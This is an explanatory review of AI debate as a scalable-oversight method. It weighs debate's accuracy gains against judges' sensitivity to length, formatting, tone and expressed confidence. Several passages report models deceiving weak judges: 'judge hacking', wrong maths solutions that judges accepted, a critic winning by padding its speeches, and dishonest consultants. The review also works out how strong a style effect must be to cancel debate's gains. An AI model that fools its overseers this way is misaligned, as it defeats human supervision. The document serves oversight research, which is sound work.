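# How the effects of presentation on judges compare in size with the accuracy gains from AI debate

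## What debate experiments and presentation-bias studies each measure

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a judge who knows less than either decides who is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker language model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and several research groups have since measured how much it improves judges' accuracy. Other researchers, mostly working separately, have measured how judges react to an answer's length, formatting, tone and expressed confidence. Both human and model judges respond to these features whether or not the answer is correct.

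Developers need something like debate because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, which they can often do even for tasks they couldn't demonstrate themselves, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, the model's answers have flaws too subtle for people to notice, so training rewards answers that look right, whether or not they are.

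Judges that are models rather than people can also be misled. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider it natural for developers to use one generation of model to judge the next, so the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. In their mathematics experiments, a model trained against a weaker judge without debate learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call this kind of exploitation of a judge's beliefs and biases "judge hacking".

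In the original debate game, two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to tell the judge what is wrong with the other's case. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither agent can add anything that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to assess the last point in dispute and never compares the two destinations in full.

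A result from complexity theory supports the idea. A judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can settle problems in the class NP by checking one expert's answer. The same judge can settle problems in the class PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which include NP and probably much more. However, the proof models the judge as a fixed algorithm, so it does not show what sways a human reader.

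The argument for debate then depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and training systems to win debates trains them to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues call the premise an empirical matter and list ways it could fail. A refutation only helps if the judge gives it due weight, and people judge arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion. A judge may also keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has exposed another of the speaker's points as misleading.

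Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that models won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and that this advantage grew with the model's overall persuasiveness. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found the same advantage on a wider set of tasks, but it did not clearly grow with persuasiveness. Carro and colleagues (2026) studied judges deliberating with one another rather than debaters, and found a disadvantage for correct answers in panels of similar language models. A minority judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In diverse panels the pattern reversed.

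### One question under two protocols

Many debate experiments use reading comprehension questions about a story that the debaters have read and the judge has not. Suppose the question is why the engineer of a damaged freighter switches off the radio. Answer A, the correct one, is that she wants to save power for the air pumps. Answer B is that she is hiding from another ship.

In a debate, the experimenters assign one debater to each answer. Each writes an opening without seeing the other's. The debater for A quotes an entry in the ship's log that the batteries will last two days. The debater for B quotes the engineer: "Nobody must know where we are." Software marks quotations that match the story word for word, so the judge knows both are real. In the next round, each debater replies to the other's opening. The debater for A points out that the engineer says this line several chapters before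 the accident, about a different voyage, and the debater for B has no good reply. After the last round, the judge chooses A or B.

Khan and colleagues fix the debate at three rounds with at most 150 words per argument, and their model judges read each transcript twice, the second time with the speakers' order swapped. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let human judges decide when to stop and have them state a probability for each answer after every round. Each judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. This rewards honest probabilities and discourages unnecessary rounds.

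Consultancy, the usual comparison, removes one debater. A single consultant argues for A in half of the runs and for B in the other half. The judge still sees both answers and can ask questions. A consultant arguing for B produces the same quotation about nobody knowing where they are. The judge may ask when the engineer says it, but the consultant can answer vaguely, and nobody else is there to supply the context. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies between humans to the judge's failure to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The consultant is allowed to write twice as much per round as a single debater, so the judge has about the same amount to read in both protocols.

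Judge accuracy in debate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer when two copies of the same model argue the two sides. In consultancy it is the average of two shares:

accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant argues for the correct answer + accuracy when the consultant argues for the wrong one)

When half the consultants argue for the right answer and half for the wrong one, a judge who believes all of them scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. The average is 50%, no better than guessing. The average also depends on how well the consultants lie. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were correct more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), probably because its lies were easy to spot.

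Kenton, Siegel and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant must argue for a falsehood half the time, and researchers have added others. In the simplest, the unaided baseline, the judge sees the question and the candidate answers but no arguments. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In double consultancy, which *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes, two experts write their cases independently and the judge reads both in random order, with no rebuttals. The debate gain is judge accuracy after debate minus accuracy under one of these baselines, in percentage points. It ranges from slightly below zero to nearly thirty points, depending on the baseline and the task.

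Some experiments instead have the judge label a single solution correct or incorrect. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) have one model propose the solution and another agree or disagree with it. They report macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, because plain accuracy would overstate the performance of a judge who nearly always gives the same label.

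### Four presentation features

A presentation effect is a change in the judge's verdict or confidence caused by how an argument is expressed rather than whether it is correct. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give a working test, which is to hold answer quality fixed, change something irrelevant to the task, and see whether verdicts shift systematically. Four such features matter here. Length is the number of words an argument uses to express its content. Formatting is visible layout, such as bold type, lists and headings. Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds, from hedged to categorical. Tone is how cheerful, sad, angry, fearful, harsh or friendly the wording sounds.

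The argument for answer A can differ in each of them while its content stays the same:

| Feature | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The log gives the batteries two days. Switching off the radio saves power for the air pumps. | If we turn to the ship's log, we find that it gives the batteries two days, two days being the figure in the log. Switching off the radio is therefore a step that saves power, and the power it saves is power for the air pumps. |
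| Formatting | The log gives the batteries two days. Switching off the radio saves power for the air pumps. | **Evidence:** the log gives the batteries two days. **Conclusion:** switching off the radio saves power for the air pumps. |
| Expressed confidence | The log seems to give the batteries two days. Switching off the radio might save power for the air pumps. | The log indisputably gives the batteries two days. Switching off the radio certainly saves power for the air pumps. |
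| Tone | What a lovely detail: the log gives the batteries two days. Switching off the radio saves power for the air pumps. | Anyone who had bothered to open the log would know that it gives the batteries two days. Switching off the radio saves power for the air pumps. |

Experiments rarely separate wording from content cleanly. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) lengthened one side of a debate using instructions that called for an additional supporting reason, so the longer side also had more content. Confidence is also hard to separate from content, because a hedged claim is strictly weaker than an unhedged one. If speakers hedge in proportion to their doubts, judges are right to take hedging into account.

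Researchers also disagree about what counts as a bias. Zhou and colleagues treat a judge's failure to spot a fallacy as an ordinary error of competence. Liu and colleagues and Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026) count it as a bias.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Debate experiments count how often judges reach the correct verdict on questions with known answers, while many bias studies count how often verdicts change between two answers of similar quality. In the tone and padding tests that Lukassen and colleagues ran, both answers reach the correct result, but one is less clear and coherent. Their main measure is the share of verdicts that change after the tone or padding is rewritten, minus the share that change when the judge receives the same prompt again. They also report accuracy, but they count a verdict as accurate if it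 favors the clearer answer, so a judge marked wrong has still chosen an answer with the correct result.

Zhou and colleagues use pairs with a better and a worse answer, and they report the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. That figure doesn't count wrong verdicts that become correct. Across twelve kinds of bias, 384 of the correct verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, became wrong, or 10.2% of those it had at first, while 291 wrong verdicts became correct. The net loss was 93 correct verdicts out of 4,504 verdicts in total, about two percentage points of accuracy.

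The effect of a presentation feature on accuracy depends as much on which side has the feature as on how strongly the judge reacts to it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is the longer one minus its accuracy when the correct answer is the shorter one. A judge who is right 80% of the time when the correct answer is longer and 60% when it is shorter has a length bias of 20 points. If the two cases are equally common, the judge's overall accuracy is 70%, and a judge with no length bias might score the same.

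Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, come closer to what a debate experiment measures because they report how often the judge picks the true answer. They add assertive phrases such as "It is definitively established that" to the wrong answer and "It is possible that" to the right one. But their judges read two fixed texts, so nobody responds to the confident wrong answer by defending the right one, as a debater would.

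Debate experiments can miss effects of presentation because their designers usually restrict some presentation features. Khan and colleagues set word limits partly to counter their model judges' preference for longer arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that without a limit, the critic's speeches grew much longer and it won almost every time by exploiting that preference. Accuracy figures from debates with word limits therefore come from judges whom the rules partly shielded from the effect of length. Michael and colleagues looked for the influence of style afterwards by tagging the causes of each mistaken verdict, and attributed 8% of the mistakes in human debates, roughly two debates, to rhetoric and style. Tagging only catches influence that someone notices, so to find the rest, an experimenter has to change an argument's style, keep its substance and compare the verdicts.

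Liu and colleagues generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits, altered the style of either the correct or the incorrect side, and had 369 people judge one debate each. Verdicts moved towards the altered side. Only one of the four alterations, added length, is among the features above. The others were jargon, fallacies and anchoring (steering the judge with an early piece of information). The researchers kept only altered debates that had already swayed at least one of six model judges, so the effect may be larger than it would be in an unselected set.

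It is still unknown whether a feature unrelated to truth, such as longer or more confident wording, could change verdicts as much as debate improves them. If debate raises a judge's correct verdicts from 70 in 100 to 80, such wording on the wrong side would have to make ten of those correct verdicts wrong to cancel the gain.

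## How much accuracy debate adds, and over which baseline

In the first experiments on reading comprehension, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues recount. In these two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers in front of human judges, first in one-turn debates and then in two-turn debates. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Several later experiments used its hard subset, which contains questions that most annotators got wrong when they had only 45 seconds to look at the text, but that annotators without a time limit got right. In these later debates, one side defends the right answer and the other defends the wrong answer that annotators marked as the best distractor.

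### Stories the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues ran debates between people, most of them members of New York University's debate team. The debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and the judge could question both sides. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a mistaken official answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that Michael and colleagues attributed the contrast with the earlier null results to the length, flexibility and interactivity of their debates.

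When GPT-4 argued both sides, debate no longer improved accuracy. Judges were correct in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 debated poorly, and repeated quotations made up 35% of the quoted text in its debates, compared with 3% in debates between people. Under the scoring rule, judges averaged −1.20 after a GPT-4 debate, lower than the −1 (log₂ 0.5) they would have scored by answering 50% at the start and stopping.

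Khan and colleagues obtained a clear gain from model debaters a few months later. They used GPT-4 Turbo and picked each argument from sixteen drafts for its persuasiveness. Human judges were correct 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% unaided. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the distance between having no information and having all of it:

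(debate − unaided) ÷ (full text − unaided) = (76 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) ≈ 0.6

Human judges who questioned the debaters between rounds did no better than those who read a finished transcript.

Arnesen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate copies of itself and convince the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. The judge was 4 points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge also became more convincing, but they did not make the judge more accurate. Averaged over the stages of training, accuracy was 77% after debate and 68% after consultancy.

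### Questions the judge can see in full

In all of these experiments the debaters have a text that the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues added tasks without that advantage, including mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated and four models judged. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but its gain over the judge answering alone depended on whether the debaters had information the judge lacked. When they had an article the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate than alone, though Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself and so had no stronger model to learn from.

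Some judges failed to use helpful arguments from the debate. The researchers read twelve logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, and traced eleven of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. In many of these cases, the honest debater had already pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

Debate did even worse in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, which uses expert-level questions with no hidden text. Judges were correct 49.2% of the time after a standard debate. Picking between the two answers at random would give about 50%, because the paper uses questions on which two models disagree and one is right.

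Their alternative lets the models change their minds. In each round, both models identify the crux, meaning the premise or step on which the disagreement turns. Each then revises its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange stops when they agree, or after a maximum number of rounds, and the judge then gives a verdict. Judges reached 62.1% this way. Apart from small errors by the judge, accuracy under this protocol is the sum of two parts:

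accuracy ≈ share of questions where both models end on the right answer + share where they still disagree × judge's accuracy on those questions

A weak judge affects only the second part, which shrinks as the models agree more often. But the researchers assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model would defeat either protocol. Irving and colleagues designed debate for models that nobody can trust in this way, so the 12.9-point advantage is little evidence of how well debate would work with them.

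Using newer models, Elasky and colleagues found clear gains over open consultancy, which has no critic, in three of five model pairings. The tasks were programming and logic problems where nothing was hidden from the judge. Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. When Qwen3.5-35B judged a larger Qwen model, the gain was 14.0 points with the original judge prompt and 7.3 with a simpler one. There was no clear effect when gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B (1.4 points) or when Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3.5-35B (−0.2 points).

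Debate helped where the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and where the judge checked the critic's objection for itself. Neither condition held with the gpt-oss judge, which did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Debate also added less when the judge was stronger. When they replaced the Qwen judge with one as large as the debaters, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5 but hardly changed after debate, so debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

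The choice of metric makes these gains look larger. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), a follow-up to that study, also reports plain accuracy. Debate added 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three pairings that gained and about one point on the other two. On newly added mathematics problems, it added 1.5 to 5.0 points.

The researchers prefer macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges too ready to agree. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who accepts everything scores 60.8% in accuracy but only 37.8 in macro-F1. One commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 rewards balanced guessing, so debate could look better just by making judges agree less. The researchers calculated that such a shift could explain about one point of the 14-point gain for the Qwen pairing on code. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on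 right and wrong solutions, also rose by 13 to 14 points on the three pairings. The metric therefore doesn't create the gain, but the plain-accuracy figures are the ones to compare with other debate experiments.

### Judges who already hold an opinion

Judges often already have a view on public questions, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it, with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as debater and consultant. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Accuracy after debate was therefore about 7 points higher than in the judges' first answers and 10 points higher than after consultancy.

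Most of the gap came from judges with mainstream beliefs, who did 15.2 points better after debate than after consultancy. The gap for sceptical judges was 4.7 points, too small to be statistically distinguishable from chance. When the consultant was wrong, only 39.5% of mainstream judges who had started out right kept their correct answer. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

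Carro and colleagues asked human judges about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as "mirror life" or early supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, below chance, so some of its 16-point rise may be a return towards 50%. It is safer to compare the final accuracies, which differ by 8.8 points. Another group of judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. They were correct 58.4% of the time, nearly the same as judges who answered about the debated claim.

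In the same study, the effect of debate on model judges' accuracy ranged from clear gains to a large loss. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate, and fell further after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate, about the level of guessing.

The researchers also used prompts to give judges a true or a false general belief about each topic. With these prompts, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. Debate reinforced whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 was given, so its accuracy improved slightly with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones.

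### Why the baseline decides the size of the gain

In Khan and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy over the unaided baseline by 28 points for both model and human judges. Over consultancy, it raised accuracy by 22 points for the model judges but only 10 for the humans. The model judges gained more over consultancy because they tended to agree with the consultant. Arnesen and colleagues note that Khan's judge agreed with the most persuasive consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge who always agrees scores 50%, so the model judges' 54% in consultancy mostly reflects credulity. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their own judge to remove this habit, and it gained 9 points from debate over consultancy.

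The credulous judge would look much better if the consultant could choose its answer. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. A judge who agreed with every choice would score 88%, 84% and 71% instead of 50%, without having judged any better. In general,

accuracy = *c* × *h* + (1 − *c*) × *d*

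where *c* is the share of questions on which the consultant defends the correct answer, *h* is the judge's accuracy on those questions and *d* is the judge's accuracy on the rest. Ordinary consultancy, with assigned answers, fixes *c* at 0.5.

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, but that gap might have disappeared if the human consultants had chosen which answer to defend. Judges were right in 60% of consultancies with a dishonest consultant, which implies about 88% with an honest one. If the consultants had chosen their own answers (open consultancy) and been right 88% of the time, judges would have scored 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.60, or about 85%. This estimate may be too high, because consultants' own mistakes probably fall on harder questions. If judges caught only 40% of those mistakes, their overall accuracy would still be 82%.

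In a direct comparison by Kenton and colleagues, judges on tasks with a hidden text were more accurate after open consultancy than after a debate in which one side had chosen its answer. When the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed the mistake far more often in debate, where an opponent disputed it, but they also rejected more correct answers in debate.

Michael and colleagues defend assigned consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, where a model has learned to sound truthful without being so. They test this case by instructing the model to argue for a falsehood. Because they assign the wrong answer half the time, the judge also starts with the same odds as in a debate, where one of the two sides is always right. They acknowledge that a model trained on human approval may well be right more than half the time.

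Elasky and colleagues think open consultancy is the cleaner comparison because nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong. The commenter who questioned their metric also disagreed with this choice, arguing that oversight research needs to test adversarial settings and that a critic who is free to agree with the proposer is more like a grading aid than a debater.

Comparing debate with assigned consultancy measures how much an opponent helps when the system tries to deceive the judge half the time. Comparing it with open consultancy measures how much an opponent adds when the system mostly gives the answer it rates as most likely to be correct, which is closer to how people use models now. A gain over assigned consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate improves on current practice.

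#### What remains when the judge reads both cases

Arnesen and colleagues tested two setups between consultancy, where judges were 68% accurate, and debate, where they were 77% accurate. Accuracy was 72% with ensembled consultancy, in which the judge assesses a separate consultancy for each of the two answers and the researchers average the results. It was 75% with double consultancy, in which the judge can compare the two cases directly. Debate adds rebuttals. Seven of the nine points therefore came from hearing the case for both answers, and at most two came from the exchange between the sides. Training may account for some of those two points, because the researchers trained the debaters against opponents but trained the consultants alone.

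In Elasky and colleagues' tests on code, adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate. Macro-F1 rose from 69.5 with one consultant to 71.7 with two for the larger Qwen judge, but fell from 69.4 to 63.8 for the smaller one. Elasky's consultants each defend their own solution, and nobody argues that either solution is wrong, whereas Arnesen's two consultants always defend opposing answers, so one of them argues for the correct answer. Double consultancy comes close to debate when the second consultant argues the opposing case, and adds little when it only defends another solution.

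Other results also suggest that rebuttals add little to model judges' accuracy. Khan's model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no effect. In Arnesen's experiments, one-turn debates were as accurate as two-turn debates. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the whole gain came from the critic's opening statement. Human judges may make better use of rebuttals. Michael and colleagues attributed a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in human debates partly to judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

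#### Evidence or argument

On questions about a story the judge can't read, any protocol that shows the judge relevant passages will beat the unaided baseline, since an unaided judge can do little more than guess. Khan and colleagues tested the debaters' quotations and arguments separately. Model judges were more accurate when they saw only the quotations than when they saw both, and less accurate when they saw only the arguments. The arguments helped the side that was wrong, but the researchers kept them because they make debates easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

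Much of the 28-point gain over the unaided baseline therefore reflects how well debaters find evidence when software checks each quotation. Kenton and colleagues note that supervisors of very capable systems may have no such software. When debaters cannot show the judge a checked passage, any gain has to come from their arguments. In 2024 that gain was small or absent. Elasky found that it can reach about 11 points in plain accuracy with current models, and Carro found that it can also be negative.

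### What each design held equal

The table lists the results alongside the presentation features that each study design kept the same for both sides. Percentages are judge accuracy unless the row gives macro-F1, and "before" means the same judges' answers before they read any arguments.

| Experiment and judges | After debate | Under other protocols | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, people | No clear gain | | Number of turns |
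| Michael and colleagues, people judging people | 84% | Consultancy 74% | 750 characters per turn, of which 250 quoted; twice that for consultants; software marks genuine quotations |
| Michael and colleagues, people judging GPT-4 | 78% | Consultancy 80% | Same limits |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 88% | Consultancy 78%, unaided 60% | 150 words per argument, 300 for consultants; three rounds; random answer positions; marked quotations |
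| Khan and colleagues, models | 76% | Consultancy 54%, unaided 48% | Same limits; each debate judged in both orders |
| Kenton and colleagues, four models | Above consultancy; mixed against unaided | Consultancy, open consultancy, unaided | 150 words per turn for debaters and consultants alike; both answer orders |
| Arnesen and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo | 77% | Consultancy 68%, ensembled 72%, double 75% | Two speeches per side; random speaker order; marked quotations |
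| Rahman and colleagues, people | 70.1% | Consultancy 60.0%, before 63.2% | Three rounds; reference sources for both sides |
| Elasky and colleagues, three pairings that gained | Macro-F1 77.3 to 90.6 | Open consultancy 61.5 to 76.6, unaided 62.1 to 71.9 | Fixed budget per speech; same solution under every protocol; critic always second |
| Elasky and colleagues, two pairings that did not | Macro-F1 73.9 to 79.1 | Open consultancy 74.1 to 77.7, unaided 72.9 to 78.9 | Same |
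| Carro and colleagues, people | 57.6% | Consultancy 48.8%, before 41.3% | 100 words per turn; three turns; both speaker orders |
| Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | Before 84.9% | Same |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.0% | Consultancy 76.6%, before 85.3% | Same |
| Carro and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | 47.5% | Before 72.3% | Same |
| *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution*, models | 49.2% | Collaborative protocol 62.1% | Number of turns |

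Designers controlled length more often than any other feature. Khan and colleagues rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, after a tournament had shown that their model judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues gave consultants the same 150 words per turn as debaters, but a debate has two speakers, so its judge could have twice as much argument to read as the judge of the consultancy it was compared with.

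Most designs also balanced the order of the speakers or answers. The exception is Elasky and colleagues' proposer-critic format, where the critic always speaks second. Carro and colleagues cite evidence that judges can favour the second speaker. A judge with that bias would still have gained accuracy in the proposer-critic experiments, because the critic was usually right. In the follow-up post, the researchers suspect that their judges often agreed with the critic without scrutiny, and the judges did much worse on questions the critic got wrong.

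None of these designs matched the two sides for tone or expressed confidence. In most of them, copies of one model argued both sides, which should make their formatting and style similar. Their confidence can still differ, because developers train these models to be honest. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, so the researchers chose plausible wrong answers, partly to reduce this. Some of debate's measured gain may therefore come from presentation that favoured the correct answer, and judges would not get that help from a model with no reluctance to lie.

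### The range of gains for each baseline

The gains below are in percentage points of accuracy except where the table gives macro-F1.

| Baseline | Smallest debate gain | Largest debate gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | −25 (Gemma-3-4B in Carro's study) | 28 (human and model judges in Khan's study) |
| Consultancy with assigned answers | −2 (people judging GPT-4 in Michael's study) | 22 (model judges in Khan's study) |
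| Double consultancy | 2 (Arnesen's study) | About 12 in macro-F1 (larger Qwen judge in Elasky's study) |
| Open consultancy | Below zero (hidden-text tasks in Kenton's study) | 11, or 16 in macro-F1 (Claude Opus 4.5 in Elasky's study) |
| Collaborative disagreement resolution | −13 | −13 |

Results vary much less for human judges than for models. Apart from the early GPT-4 debates, the gain over assigned consultancy was 10 points in Michael's, Khan's and Rahman's studies and 9 in Carro's, although the questions ranged from science fiction stories to COVID-19.

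## Putting both kinds of measurement on one scale

Comparing presentation effects with debate gains requires converting each figure from bias studies into a number of correct verdicts gained or lost, but some figures can't be converted.

### Which measures convert to accuracy

A preference shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge picks the answer that has a feature. It converts directly to a change in accuracy if it is clear which answer had the feature. A ten-point rise is a ten-point gain in accuracy if the feature was on the correct answer, and a ten-point loss if it was on the wrong one.

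The share of verdicts that judges change can't be converted into a change in accuracy, because it doesn't show how many of the changes were toward the correct answer. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to one of two answers and counted how often judges changed their verdicts. When the citation was on the worse answer, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 36% of its verdicts and its accuracy rose from 59% to 94%. When the citation was on the better answer, it changed 32% of them and its accuracy fell to 27%, because it distrusted the citations and turned against the answer that had them. The share of changed verdicts is only an upper limit on how far accuracy can move.

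An Elo gap converts to a win rate. In the formula that Khan and colleagues use, a debater whose rating is higher by *E* points wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*E*/400))

Giving each debater separate Elo ratings for arguing correct and wrong answers puts the advantage of being right on the same scale as persuasiveness. An accuracy of 76%, for example, means the correct side leads by 200 Elo points. An Elo gap between two debaters measures a presentation effect only if they differ in nothing but presentation.

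A regression coefficient can be converted to the common scale if the regression predicts which answer wins. In a logistic regression, a feature's coefficient is the amount the feature adds to the log-odds of winning, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Lukassen and colleagues instead modelled whether a verdict changes. They found that the odds of a change were 6.7 times as high with a citation on the better answer as with an irrelevant note. That ratio has the same problem as the share of changed verdicts.

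A shift in confidence can be converted into a change in verdict only if the judge's starting confidence is known. A ten-point drop reverses the verdict if the judge starts at 55%, but not if the judge starts at 90%. Lukassen and colleagues could observe this in typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In four of their tests, the median model's probability moved by more than ten points without changing the verdict in 19% to 24% of prompts, which was about as often as the verdict changed.

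Length bias is the gap in accuracy between cases where the correct answer is longer and cases where it is shorter. It can be converted to the common scale only if the study reports both accuracies, because the same gap can come from a weak or a strong effect. Under the model below, accuracies of 80% and 60% imply that the longer of two equally good answers wins 62% of the time. Accuracies of 99% and 79%, which are also 20 points apart, imply that it wins 84% of the time.

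### A model of one feature in a debate

The following model is an original calculation and does not come from any of the studies. It assumes that the judge's verdict depends on two things that add up in log-odds: how well the debate reveals the truth, and how strongly a presentation feature attracts the judge. Let

- *a* be the log-odds of debate accuracy, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) for an accuracy of *p*;
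- *b* be the log-odds of the matched-quality win rate, so that *b* = 0 when the feature has no effect;
- s be the logistic function, s(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns log-odds back into a probability.

The chance of a correct verdict is then s(*a* + *b*) when the feature favours the correct side and s(*a* − *b*) when it favours the wrong side. If it favours the wrong side in a share *q* of debates,

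accuracy = (1 − *q*) × s(*a* + *b*) + *q* × s(*a* − *b*)

The break-even effect is the value of *b* that brings accuracy down to the baseline when *q* = 1, so it equals *a* minus the log-odds of the baseline. Khan's human judges were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy, or 7.3 correct verdicts for every wrong one after debate and 3.5 after consultancy. To reduce the first ratio to the second, a feature has to multiply the odds of the wrong side by about 2.1, which corresponds to a *b* of 0.73. An argument with such a feature would win about 67 of 100 comparisons against equally good arguments without it.

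The table gives the break-even effect over assigned consultancy for the studies in which debate helped.

| Experiment and judges | Debate | Consultancy | *b* | Break-even win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, models | 76% | 54% | 0.99 | 73% | 172 |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 88% | 78% | 0.73 | 67% | 126 |
| Michael and colleagues, people | 84% | 74% | 0.61 | 65% | 106 |
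| Arnesen and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo | 77% | 68% | 0.45 | 61% | 79 |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 70.1% | 60.0% | 0.45 | 61% | 78 |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 57.6% | 48.8% | 0.35 | 59% | 62 |

The break-even effect, meaning the presentation effect just strong enough to cancel a gain from debate, can differ a lot between gains of similar size. Debate added about ten percentage points to human judges' accuracy in both Khan's and Rahman's studies, but Rahman's judges were less accurate to begin with. The same shift in log-odds changes more verdicts when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 90%, so a weaker presentation effect would cancel the gain in Rahman's study.

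The break-even win rate depends even more on the baseline. It is 83% (276 Elo points) when debate is compared with Khan's unaided human judges, who were right 60% of the time, but only 53% (19 Elo points) when debate is compared with double consultancy in Arnesen's study, where judges were right 75% of the time. Almost any measurable preference for a style would cancel the small gain over double consultancy if the style always favoured the wrong side.

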